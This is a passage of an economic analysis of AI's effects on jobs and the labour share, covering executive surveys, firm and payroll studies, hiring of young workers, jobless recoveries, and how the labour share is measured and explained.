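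This is the best evidence that productivity growth does not usually reduce total employment. It shows little about what happens to the people who lose their jobs, since an invoice clerk may not become a builder, and the new job may be in another town.

Another reason to doubt that AI will repeat the result is that the offset depends on customers' industries needing people to expand. Unlike steelmaking technology, AI can do some of the work in car design, accounting and sales all at once, so an industry that gets cheaper inputs may expand without hiring much. The more general AI becomes, the less useful the 1970–2007 record is for predicting its effects. Home care, construction and restaurants still need people, though, and they can absorb a lot of spending.

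### What executives report and expect

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69 per cent of the firms used AI, but more than 90 per cent of executives said it had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89 per cent saw no effect on productivity, defined as sales per employee.

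They expected larger effects over the next three years. On average, they thought AI would raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent, so about half of the gain would go to more output and half to fewer workers. Output would grow a little over half as fast as productivity, which is what would happen if the price elasticity of demand were about 0.6 and firms passed the whole gain on in lower prices. American executives expected larger changes, with productivity up 2.3 per cent and employment down 1.2 per cent.

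Yotzov and colleagues also asked about a sixth of their British sample how their firms would make any job cuts, and only executives who expected AI to reduce employment answered. They expected about two thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people and the rest from more departures. This figure often appears as if it covered all four countries, as in NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a short summary of the survey.

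Employees are more optimistic. In a survey that asked about 3,000 American workers the same questions, respondents on average expected AI to raise employment at their firm by 0.5 per cent and productivity by 0.9 per cent over three years. Executives decide on hiring, so their answers are probably the better guide, although they may also hear more sales talk about AI.

The executives' averages are less precise than they look because respondents chose among five ranges, such as "a cut of less than 5 per cent", and Yotzov and colleagues assigned a number to each. If a small cut usually means 1 per cent rather than the assumed 2.5, the true average is smaller.

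The executives' past forecasts for their own firms have been good but not precise. In one of the national panels, when a firm expected its employment to grow 10 percentage points faster than another's, it typically grew less than 5 points faster. Those forecasts covered one year of ordinary business, so forecasting the effects of a new technology over three years should be harder.

British firms in wholesale and retail trade expected to cut 2 per cent of jobs because of AI, and hotels and restaurants 1.8 per cent. Information and communications firms expected the biggest productivity gain, 2.8 per cent. The largest expected gains and the largest expected cuts are therefore in different industries, as one would predict if demand differs between them.

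*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 750 American executives, likewise found little sign of a near-term fall in total employment. Large companies expected job cuts and small ones expected modest gains. Executives expected fewer routine clerical jobs and relatively more skilled technical ones. They also thought AI had raised productivity by more than their firms' figures showed. Baslandze and colleagues suspect that revenue takes time to catch up, but the executives may be overestimating AI.

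The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to cut employment by 0.7 per cent, which would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs in the four countries. This estimate leaves out the two main ways employment has recovered in the past. A survey of existing firms cannot count jobs at companies that do not exist yet, and the researchers did not ask executives what would happen if AI made their customers richer.

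### What firms' records show

Researchers who link AI use to firms' accounts mostly find no job losses, and sometimes find job gains. Economists at the European Investment Bank and the Bank for International Settlements (Aldasoro and colleagues, 2026) combined survey answers with the accounts of more than 12,000 firms. They estimated that adopting AI raised output per worker by about 4 per cent and did not reduce employment.

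Successful firms may be more likely to buy AI, which would bias a simple comparison of adopters with other firms. The economists therefore predicted each European firm's adoption from that of similar American firms. This only partly solves the problem, because an industry that is booming in America may also be booming in Europe.

Comparing firms that use AI with those that don't can easily confuse cause and effect. Suppose firms that adopt AI were already adding 3 per cent to their staff each year and other firms 1 per cent, and AI changes neither rate. Comparing the two groups after adoption would make AI appear to add two percentage points to annual job growth. Yotzov and colleagues found that British AI users were larger, more productive and better paying than other firms. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), a study of the largest American companies, found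 that technology companies with more employees had adopted AI more deeply, while adoption had no significant link to revenue per employee. The link between headcount and adoption does not show that AI creates jobs.

In France, AI's effect on jobs has depended on what firms use it for. Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2025) found that French firms that adopted AI between 2018 and 2020 increased employment and sales faster, on average, than other firms. Those that used it for tasks such as computer security added jobs, while those that used it for administrative work lost them. Few studies can make this distinction, because most don't record how firms use AI. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, found that only four of 44 recent studies of AI in firms did so.

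The French data also come from before ChatGPT, when firms used AI mostly for prediction and pattern recognition. They are weak evidence about software that can write letters and code.

Adopters can also grow at their rivals' expense. Another French study, by Daron Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Pascual Restrepo (2020), examined 55,390 manufacturing firms, 598 of which adopted industrial robots between 2010 and 2015. The adopters added jobs, but their competitors lost so many that robot adoption was associated with lower employment overall.

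This problem affects the most optimistic American result. According to a co-author's account in Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung*, Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis compared the same industry in different states, where its exposure to AI can differ. The oil business in Texas, for example, employs more programmers than the one in Oklahoma. Where exposure was higher by one standard deviation, a typical-sized difference, output was about 7 per cent higher and employment about 4 per cent higher, which implies that productivity rose by about 3 per cent and sales by more than twice as much. But if Texan firms win orders from Oklahoman ones, comparing the two states adds Oklahoma's loss to Texas's gain. The effect on the whole country could be much smaller, or zero.

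Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger used American résumés and job advertisements to compare firms that adopted AI with firms that did not. Junior employment fell sharply at the adopters relative to the other firms, while senior employment hardly changed, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Such a shift may not show up in a firm's total headcount, and it would not show up in the surveys of executives.

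### Young workers in payroll records

The most detailed evidence on junior staff comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) updated their study of its records, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, to June 2026. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at firms that used ADP in every month since January 2021. They ranked occupations by AI exposure and divided them into five groups.

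Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 per cent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The researchers found no comparable gap among experienced workers, and total employment in the sample grew about 6 per cent.

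The gap has widened from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent on the same measure. Earlier versions of the study reported 13 and then 16 per cent, but those figures were adjusted for changes affecting a whole firm, so treating the three headline figures as a trend would exaggerate the increase.

Most of the change came from employers hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. The rate at which young people left or lost those jobs fell at least as much as it did in the least exposed jobs.

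The most suggestive result comes from Anthropic's data on whether users of its Claude models hand over whole tasks or work through them with the model. Where the share of handed-over tasks was one standard deviation higher, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less. More joint work had no significant effect on young workers' employment and was associated with about 2 percentage points more employment growth among workers aged 41 to 49.

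Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge people learn from textbooks more easily than knowledge they gain from experience. That is plausible, but they found no sign that the link between textbook knowledge and weak hiring remains after controlling for education.

### Is AI the cause?

Other changes affected young graduates at about the same time. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet blame interest rates, which the Federal Reserve began to raise in March 2022. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) summarises their argument that exposed occupations are concentrated in industries that suffer when borrowing gets expensive, such as information and finance. Job advertisements for these occupations also began to fall before ChatGPT was released. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler blame remote work, which may make it harder to train beginners.

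Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by repeating their comparison of the most and least exposed occupations, each time controlling for another difference between them. The table shows how much lower employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed.

| What the comparison allows for | Gap, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 |
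| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0, not statistically significant |

The reply on interest rates is weaker than the table suggests. Its measure of sensitivity to rates uses data from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make or build things. By that measure, construction is highly sensitive and office work is not, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected technology companies. Timing is a better argument, since the gap kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall.

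Education is the harder problem, because adjusting for it halves the gap and nobody knows whether that adjustment is right. If AI is good at the things universities teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect, so 18 points is the better estimate. If the pandemic left recent graduates with weaker skills, the lower estimate is better.

Exposed jobs had also been on a different path from the least exposed jobs for years. They gained about 13 points on the least exposed jobs up to mid-2020, then lost about 30. Roughly 13 of those 30 points only undid the pandemic boom, but a return to normal cannot explain the other 17, which took the gap below its 2018–19 level. Even so, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* notes that with the broadest set of controls, the declines become statistically significant only in 2024, and that other causes probably explain the earlier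 declines.

Government data show a gap in the same direction, but a much smaller one. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the ADP data. The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services. They differ in education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young people in exposed jobs doing better than other young workers. Changes in how the Bureau weights its survey explain some of the difference, but the ADP sample may also exaggerate the national effect.

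Using government records that match employees to employers, Tucker (2026) found in *You're (not) Hired* that hiring of 22- to 24-year-olds dropped soon after ChatGPT's release in the industries and states most exposed to AI. Tucker estimates that their employment fell 12 per cent over ten quarters, and attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline to interest rates.

*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which uses official household survey data up to September 2026, also finds a relative decline. But it warns that this does not establish a general loss of young people's jobs, and it cannot rule out interest rates as a cause.

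Danish records give another reason to doubt that AI is responsible. Humlum and Vestergaard, whose study of earnings found no effect from chatbots, saw the same pattern by age in Denmark, but the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that it was unrelated to whether firms encouraged their staff to use AI. If AI were the cause, we would expect the firms that promote it to have cut back most, as Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found in America. The studies may measure different things, because encouraging employees to use a chatbot is a much smaller step than building AI into a company's operations.

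AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some office jobs, but by less than 19 per cent, and the effect on total employment is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up about 7.4 per cent of the ADP sample in 2022, and 57 per cent of them worked in the two groups most exposed to AI. Even if AI caused the whole 19 per cent gap, the sample would have only about 0.9 per cent more jobs without AI.

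This helps explain how employment can fall for beginners even though studies find little or no effect on total employment. The Budget Lab at Yale, for instance, found little relationship between AI exposure and changes in total American employment.

### Why firms cut hiring before they cut staff

Employers can shrink their workforce without laying anyone off by not replacing people who leave. In September 2026 American employers hired the equivalent of 3.4 per cent of their workforce and laid off 1 per cent, according to Lichtenberg. Total employment barely changed, so more than 2 per cent of workers must have left for other reasons. The 0.7 per cent cut that executives expect over three years is smaller than the share who leave in an ordinary month.

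This also means that young people could bear most of the adjustment even if AI affected every age group equally, because they are more likely than older workers to be looking for a job. A general hiring slowdown would hurt beginners for the same reason, even without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap also appears among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that need no degree, where exposed and unexposed workers depend on new hiring to a more similar extent.

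History suggests that job losses may follow a hiring slowdown. Joseph Briggs, an economist at the bank Goldman Sachs, studied 25 occupations that earlier technologies hit hard, including typists, travel agents and photo processors. Their employment fell by an average of 25 per cent in five years, according to *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰*, 赵's Chinese-language account of the analysis. The yearly rate at which people left or lost their jobs rose in 19 of the 25, by an average of 3.8 percentage points. The hiring rate fell in only 13, by an average of 0.7 points.

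Briggs chose these occupations because they had suffered, so they are close to the worst case. But their job losses came mostly through departures, whereas in the payroll data AI has so far reduced hiring without changing departures. One possible reason for the difference is that the United States has not had a recession since ChatGPT came out.

### Why cuts may wait for a recession

After the 1981–82 recession, US employment took about a year of recovery to return to its pre-recession level. It took almost two years after the 1990–91 recession, more than three after the 2001 recession, and nearly five after the 2007–09 recession. Output recovered much sooner each time. Economists call these jobless recoveries.

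Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu linked jobless recoveries to the automation of routine jobs, such as clerical and machine work, which are easier to automate because they follow set procedures. Nearly 90% of the losses in these jobs since the mid-1980s happened within a year of a recession. Employers used technology to replace people in bursts, even though the technology itself improved gradually.

Firms have good reason to wait until orders weaken before reorganising work around new software. Reorganising takes staff away from serving customers, which costs more when orders are strong. Murat Tasci, an economist at JPMorgan, made this argument about AI in a note quoted in Axios' *The next jobs downturn could mean an AI-induced purge* (2025). He wrote that the next recession might displace workers on a large scale in jobs that are mainly non-routine mental work.

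Managers may also keep people for reasons that have little to do with output. The political writer Richard Hanania, whom Lichtenberg quotes, lists eight, including having someone to share the blame with and not wanting to feel guilty about cutting jobs. Companies can afford to keep these people while profits are good, but this is harder in a recession, when managers also have an excuse to cut jobs.

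In an October 2026 Goldman Sachs analysis of decades of data, Briggs found that the share of Americans in routine jobs held steady in good times, fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover afterwards (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*).

Briggs also estimated that when technology raises productivity by 1 per cent, unemployment rises by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points and the effect fades after about two years. The effect is 0.1 to 0.2 points larger when unemployment is already rising. In the 25 occupations, each extra percentage point of national unemployment went with a further 4 per cent fall in employment over five years.

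These effects are modest for a 1 per cent productivity gain, but a large AI gain would multiply them. Goldman scaled up such estimates to a 15 per cent gain to forecast that AI could displace up to 9 per cent of workers.

Evidence from other rich countries seriously weakens the historical case. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels (2017) examined 71 recessions in 17 countries between 1970 and 2011. They found that employment outside the United States did not recover more slowly after recent recessions than after earlier ones, even though other rich countries also automated routine work. Industries with more routine work or more robots did not recover more slowly either. If technology alone caused jobless recoveries, these countries should have had them too. American firms can dismiss staff more easily than most European ones, so jobless recoveries may require both technology and weak job protection.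 In that case the warning applies mainly to the United States.

Goldman has so far found only faint effects of AI itself on jobs. Briggs estimated that employment in the most exposed American industries had run about 10,000 jobs below its long-run trend over three months, and that hiring for AI-related construction had roughly filled the gap. According to 赵, the same October note found that service industries that used more AI had significantly higher unemployment, but the link with weaker job growth was not statistically significant. Human Resources Director reported that another Goldman note, four days later, found both links significant, so the result on job growth is not strong evidence.

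Nearly all the evidence on generative AI and jobs therefore comes from a period when, according to this theory, job cuts should be smallest. Layoffs stayed historically low in 2026, and Goldman's economists expect low hiring and few layoffs to continue for another year. They do not forecast a recession for 2027.

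## Profits and the falling labour share

While pay has lagged productivity, American company owners have done very well. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that nonfinancial corporations' profit per unit of output rose by 18.7 per cent over the four quarters to the third quarter of 2026, while their labour costs per unit fell by 0.8 per cent.

Lower labour costs account for little of that rise. Suppose a company sells a product for $100, spends $60 on staff and $25 on equipment, interest and taxes, and keeps $15 as profit. A 0.8 per cent fall in labour costs would save it about 50 cents, while an 18.7 per cent rise in profit would add $2.80. With these invented but fairly typical proportions, most of the extra profit must have come from higher prices or savings on other costs.

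After-tax profits were 12.2 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) in the third quarter, up from 10.7 per cent at the end of 2024 and 5.8 per cent in 2000, according to Baker's *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High* (2026). The comparison with 2000 exaggerates how much owners have gained at workers' expense, because part of the increase came from Congress cutting the federal corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 per cent in 2017.

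### The labour share from 1947 to 2026

The labour share is a better guide to how income is divided between workers and owners. The table gives the Bureau's measure for nonfarm business. The figures come from releases of different dates, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Period | Labour share, per cent | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s peak | about 65 | Grossman and Oberfield (2022), in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* |
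| Average of the 1980s | 62.4 | Scheid (2026) |
| First quarter of 2000 | 63.9 | Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026) |
| 2013 | about 56 | Grossman and Oberfield |
| 2020 | about 58 | Grossman and Oberfield |
| First quarter of 2026 | 53.7 | Popular Information |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 52.7 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

The labour share fell in the early 1980s and again in the early 1990s, and recovered within a few years both times. In *Declining labor share measurement and causes* (2024), on the blog Conversable Economist, Timothy Taylor recalls expecting another recovery after the fall of the early 2000s, but it never came. The starting point for measuring that fall matters, though, because the share in early 2000 was high even by the standards of the 1980s. People were then cashing in large numbers of stock options, which count as pay.

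The latest drop in the labour share came almost entirely in the second and third quarters of 2026, and the two quarters look different. The November edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) reports that the share fell by 1.2 per cent in the second quarter. Unit labour costs rose at an annual rate of 1.9 per cent, so output prices must have risen at an annual rate of about 7 per cent for the share to fall that much. Prices rose much faster than labour costs, which has no obvious connection with AI.

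In the third quarter, prices rose at a rate of only about 2 per cent. The labour share fell by a further 0.7 per cent because productivity grew faster than pay. AI or an ordinary upswing could be the cause, as with the jump in productivity.

The labour share has moved so little that revisions to it matter. Hiring Lab (2026) reported a first estimate of 54.1 per cent for the first quarter of 2026, which the Bureau later cut to 53.7 per cent.

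Newspapers also quote employees' share of gross domestic income, which was 49.6 per cent in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). This measure covers the whole economy, including government and the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves, and leaves out the earnings of the self-employed, so it isn't comparable with the Bureau's 52.7 per cent.

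### What the measure counts

Economists dispute both what the Bureau counts as pay and what it counts as output.

A self-employed plumber's income pays for both the plumber's time and the use of the van and tools. To separate the two, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that self-employed people earn the same per hour for their work as employees. If this overstates their labour income, the measured labour share falls whenever self-employment shrinks, even if nothing changes for employees. Grossman and Oberfield cite an estimate by Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin that the Bureau's method, together with the decline in self-employment, accounts for about a third of the apparent fall.

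Owners of small companies can often choose whether to take their earnings as salary or as profit. Changes in tax law have made profit more attractive, so some apparent capital income is pay for the owner's work, such as that of a dentist who owns the practice.

Stock-based pay causes a similar problem. The national accounts record it as labour income only after the employee gains the right to the shares and exercises it. Until then, part of what the company has promised its staff appears as profit, so the accounts understate pay when such awards are growing. Andrea Eisfeldt, Antonio Falato and Mindy Xiaolan estimated in 2021 that counting the awards removes more than half of the fall in the labour share since the 1980s. That estimate is much larger than the others and depends on how one values shares that employees do not yet own.

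Depreciation matters because software and computers wear out or go out of date faster than buildings. Suppose a firm's output is worth $100, it pays its staff $60 and it needs $10 to replace worn-out equipment. Labour's share is 60 per cent of gross output and 66.7 per cent of output net of replacement. If the firm then relies more on software, replacement might rise to $13 and pay might fall to $58. The gross share falls to 58 per cent, but the net share is still 66.7 per cent.

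CEPR's *Actually, the Labor Share Has Not Been Declining* (2024), also by Baker, reports that the net labour share for corporations was 67.7 per cent in 1947 and 67.8 per cent in 2023. The two figures are close because the share rose in the decades before 1980 and has fallen a lot since. Profits have grown as a share of GDP since 2023, so the labour share may now be below its 1947 level.

Statisticians also now count a company's spending on software and research as investment, whereas they used to deduct it as a running cost, like electricity. If a firm earns $100, pays $60 in wages and buys $10 of software, its output was $90 under the old rule and is $100 under the new one. The accounting change alone lowers labour's share from 66.7 to 60 per cent. Karabarbounis (2023), in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, defends the new rule because software, like a machine, brings its owners income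 in later years. That seems right for measuring production, but it means that a boom in software spending lowers the share without taking anything from workers.

Finally, sales taxes and customs duties lower labour's measured share. If labour gets 61 per cent of output excluding these taxes, a new duty worth 1 per cent of output lowers the Bureau's figure by about 0.6 points.

The table shows how much of the fall remains after each correction. The corrections overlap, so their effects cannot be added up.

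| Correction | Sector and period | Fall before, points | Fall after, points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split self-employed income as in the rest of the economy | Whole economy, 1946–2022 | 9.3 | 6.5 | Karabarbounis |
| Count relabelled salaries as pay | Corporations, 1980s to 2010s | 6 to 7 | about 5 | Grossman and Oberfield |
| Deduct depreciation | Nonfinancial corporations, 1980s to 2010s | 6 to 7 | 6 to 7 | Grossman and Oberfield |
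| Remove taxes on production | Nonfarm business, 2000 to early 2026 | about 10 | about 8 | Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) |

Grossman and Oberfield report that under the old accounting rule for software and research, the current labour share is still rather low but well within the range of the past century. They conclude that the American labour share is well below its level in the 1970s and 1980s, however one measures it. The corrections make the fall smaller, and on some measures less unusual, but do not remove it.

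### No AI effect in the tax-adjusted series

Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist of S&P Global, produced the tax-adjusted series for Haver Analytics. He thinks a falling labour share would be the clearest sign that companies were adopting AI agents, programs that carry out whole tasks. Agents are close substitutes for some workers and are quickly getting cheaper, which should lead companies to move spending from wages to software.

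In Prakken's series, the labour share fell from 69 to 61 per cent between 2000 and 2022 and has not fallen since ChatGPT's release. That is strong evidence against a large AI effect up to the first quarter of 2026, when the series ends. But the Bureau's measure has dropped by another percentage point since then. For taxes alone to cause that drop, duties would have to rise by about 1.6 per cent of output, or nearly $400 billion a year, which is about twice US customs revenue in fiscal 2025. Taxes therefore probably did not cause the latest fall, though higher prices explain much of it.

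### Rival explanations, and what each implies for AI

Grossman and Oberfield found more than 12,000 works from a single decade that mention both the labour share and its decline. Taken together, they write, the proposed causes explain the fall "many times over". A simplified version of Karabarbounis's model helps to show why. It assumes that firms divide their costs between labour and capital in fixed proportions, whatever each costs:

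> labour share = (1 − α) / (μ × θ)

Here α is the weight of capital in production, which rises when machines take over tasks. The markup μ is the price of the product divided by the cost of making one more unit. The last term, θ, is the revenue one more worker would add divided by that worker's pay, so it rises when employers gain power over wages.

With α = 0.35, μ = 1.1 and θ = 1, the labour share is 59 per cent. Automation that raises α to 0.40 cuts the share to about 54 per cent, as does a rise in μ to 1.2 or in θ to 1.1. A researcher who measures only one of these changes can attribute the whole fall to it.

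When the cost of capital falls relative to wages, the labour share can rise or fall, depending on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Suppose labour gets 60 per cent of income and the relative cost of capital halves. With an elasticity of 1.25, firms buy so much more capital that labour's share drops to about 56 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.8, it rises to about 63 per cent.

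In 2014, Karabarbounis and Neiman estimated the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 1.25, and attributed about half of the worldwide fall in the labour share to cheaper investment goods. Grossman and Oberfield object that most other studies put the elasticity below one. Investment goods also got cheaper between the 1950s and the 1970s, when the labour share was stable. Karabarbounis answers that studies of single firms don't capture customers moving from firms that use a lot of labour to firms that use little.

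Automation that takes over tasks lowers the labour share whatever the elasticity of substitution, because it raises α directly. If this is the main cause, AI should lower the share most in industries where it does work without people. *Generative AI* (2025), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, raises the possibility that AI could lower the share permanently, even with full employment.

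**Large firms with low labour shares.** If two firms of equal size pay 70 and 40 per cent of their output to workers, together they pay 55 per cent. If the second grows to 60 per cent of their combined output, the combined share falls to 52, though neither firm has changed the share it pays. David Autor and colleagues found in 2020 that sales have been moving towards large firms, which have lower labour shares. On this view, AI would lower the overall labour share if large firms gained more from it than small ones. This could happen without competition weakening, because the growing firms may be more productive.

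Firms with more market power can charge a higher markup over cost, so a larger part of each sale is profit. Estimates of the rise in markups vary widely. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger found that American markups rose from about 20 to 60 per cent of cost, while Karabarbounis and Neiman found a rise of about 6 percentage points worldwide. Karabarbounis accepts that markups have risen but thinks the largest estimates make no economic sense. If rivals can easily copy a firm's use of AI, as they can with a chatbot subscription, any rise in its profits should be temporary.

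Trade may have lowered the labour share in rich countries by moving labour-intensive production abroad, leaving industries that need less labour. If so, the share should have risen in poorer countries, but Karabarbounis finds that it fell in China, India and Mexico, and in 13 of the world's 16 largest economies. Trade can still matter in other ways, such as by making imported machinery cheaper. If trade were the main cause, the past fall would be a poor guide to AI's effects, because AI affects many services that countries hardly trade.

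One explanation for the falling labour share is that unions have weakened. The share rose when the New Deal strengthened American unions in the 1930s, and its fall in Germany sped up after the labour-market reforms of the early 2000s. But it also fell in Austria, Belgium and Scandinavia, where collective bargaining still covers most workers. If this explanation is right, AI could lower the share without raising productivity, by making workers easier to replace.

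If counting software as capital explains most of the fall in the labour share, spending on AI software will lower the share further, even if pay and employment don't change. If companies rent AI instead of buying it, the subscription is a running cost for them but part of the AI company's output, so the fall would show up partly as a shift of output towards the information sector.

One theory implies that a lasting AI boom would instead raise the labour share. In *The productivity slowdown and the declining labor share*, Grossman, Helpman and colleagues (2017) argue that slower productivity growth caused the share to fall, using a model in which people choose how much education to get and capital makes skills more valuable. So far the data do not fit, since productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the 2010s and the share has kept falling, although the theory concerns long-run growth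 rates.

Grossman and Oberfield think much of the research overstates its case because it compares firms, industries or regions. Suppose a technology makes workers at some firms 10 per cent more productive, and that the elasticity of substitution is below one. At first those firms' labour shares fall. The high return then attracts investment, firms compete for workers, and wages rise across the economy until the labour share returns to its original level. A comparison between firms captures only the initial fall.

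### The study behind the 29 per cent figure

The main American evidence that AI has already lowered the labour share comes from Johnston and Makridis's *AI, Output, and Employment* (2026), which compares industries across states. According to its abstract, AI seems to have reduced the labour share. The often-cited figure that workers get only about 29 per cent of the gains from AI is not in the abstract. It comes from an article in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, where Makridis and Johnston explain the calculation.

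They estimate that industries with AI exposure one standard deviation higher had 10 per cent more output by 2024 and a 4.8 per cent larger wage bill. They assume wages normally make up 60 per cent of output. For every $100 of original output, the industry produces $10 more and pays $2.88 more in wages, or 29 per cent of the gain.

The calculation is very sensitive to the output estimate. The paper's abstract puts the output gain at 7 per cent, not 10, and with the same wage growth workers would get 41 per cent of it. The article also states that the labour share fell by five percentage points, but its figures imply a fall of 2.8 points, from 60 to 57.2 per cent, which is about 5 per cent of the initial share. With 7 per cent output growth, the share would fall by only 1.2 points.

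The remaining 71 per cent also has to cover rent, taxes and the replacement of equipment and software, so the article is wrong to suggest that it is all profit. Most of labour's part went to new employees. Employment rose by 3.9 per cent, so pay per worker rose by about 0.9 per cent, while output per worker rose by 3 to 6 per cent, depending on which output figure is right. Pass-through from productivity to pay was therefore between 15 and 30 per cent.

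The division also depended on how people used AI. Makridis and Johnston found that employment rose by about 4 per cent where AI needed human collaboration. Where AI could do tasks alone, they found no significant change in employment and a slight fall in total wages, which fits the automation explanation.

It is doubtful that AI caused these differences. They began in 2021, and Makridis and Johnston credit early business tools such as GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. But GitHub only opened Copilot to the public in June 2022, and in autumn 2023 fewer than 4 per cent of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI. So few users seem unlikely to have raised the output of whole industries by 7 or 10 per cent.

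The study allows for national booms in an industry and general booms in a state, but it cannot rule out that, say, Texan software firms grew unusually fast after the pandemic for reasons unrelated to AI. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* warns that AI exposure may coincide with pandemic over-hiring and remote work, either of which could produce such a pattern. The data end in 2024, before the most recent fall in the labour share.

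European evidence points in the same direction, with a smaller effect. Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2024) found in *Unslicing the pie* that when a region's AI innovation doubled, its labour share fell by about 0.5 to 1.6 per cent. They measured innovation by patents, which show where people invent AI rather than where they use it. Medium- and high-skilled workers lost most, mainly through lower pay rather than fewer jobs, according to Naked Capitalism's *AI and the Distribution of Income Between Capital and Labour* (2026), a reprint of a column on the same research. The data cover 2000 to 2017, so they offer little evidence about the effects of chatbots.

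### Most of the fall came before AI

By 2013, nine years before ChatGPT's release, the Bureau's measure had fallen to about 56 per cent. It had by then lost roughly 8 of the 11 points it has lost since early 2000. Generative AI cannot have caused that part of the fall, though earlier software may have.

The industries with the largest falls are also not the ones most exposed to AI. Karabarbounis compared average labour shares in 1987–2003 with those in 2005–21 and found falls in 16 of 20 industries:

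| Industry | Change in labour share, points | Share of total output, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale trade | −14.3 | 4.7 |
| Mining and oil | −13.9 | 1.4 |
| Manufacturing | −11.6 | 13.8 |
| Information | −7.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional and business services | −6.1 | 6.4 |
| Finance | −3.1 | 6.8 |

Multiplying the two columns gives each industry's rough contribution to the average fall of 6.1 points. Manufacturing and wholesale trade contributed about 2.3 points. Information, professional services and finance, where office workers now use AI most, contributed about 0.9 points. If AI becomes the main cause, these three industries should account for much more of the fall.

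### How to tell AI from profit growth in a few firms

Record profits are weak evidence that AI is replacing workers, because some of the largest gains have other causes. Baker reports that between 2019 and the second quarter of 2026, profits rose by 590 per cent in fossil fuels, 303 per cent in computers and electronics, 292 per cent in chemicals (mostly drugs) and 270 per cent in information. GDP, before adjusting for inflation, rose by 53.5 per cent. Oil companies' extra profits did not come from using AI. Chip makers earned much of theirs from AI, but by selling equipment to companies that were building data centres. Those sales would have raised profits even if AI had not yet made any customer more productive.

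Industry data could help test whether AI is lowering the labour share in the industries that use it. *AI Exposure and Industry Productivity Growth*, by Pabilonia, Meyer and Sveikauskas, matches the Bureau's productivity figures for 59 industries with the share of tasks in each that AI could change dramatically. The task shares are based on each industry's mix of occupations in 2021, before ChatGPT could affect it. Researchers could add each industry's labour share and unit profits, leaving out the industries that sell chips, cloud computing and AI models. If AI is having an effect, the labour share should fall more in exposed industries, starting after they adopt AI, and their productivity should grow faster. If the labour share fell without faster productivity growth, higher prices or weaker bargaining power would be more likely causes.

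Even this would not show whether many firms had changed or a few had grown. For that, researchers need records that link each firm's AI use to its payroll, output and profits. American agencies hold the pieces separately, in the Census Bureau's business surveys and in tax returns. With linked records, they could split the fall into two parts:

> change in the total labour share = changes within firms + changes in firms' sizes

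In the earlier example of two firms, the whole fall from 55 to 52 per cent came from the second part. If both firms had instead used AI to cut their own labour shares by three points, the total fall would be the same but would come entirely from the first part.

Linked records would also show whether a firm's labour share was already falling before it adopted AI. Successful firms may be more likely to buy AI, so researchers would have to compare adopters with similar firms that adopted later. They would also have to subtract depreciation and taxes from output, because otherwise heavy spending on software or a new tariff could look like a loss for workers.

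## What current forecasts say about the division

A forecast of the division has to cover both how large AI's gains will be and who will get them. Most published forecasts cover only the size of the gains, and economists who use the same formula can still differ on that by a factor of ten or more.

### Why one formula gives such different totals

Daron Acemoglu (2024) expects AI to add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) expect 0.5 to 1.3 points, as Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) report in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Both estimates come from multiplying the same four numbers:

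> productivity gain = labour's share of costs × share of tasks AI can do × part of those that firms do with AI × labour cost saved on each

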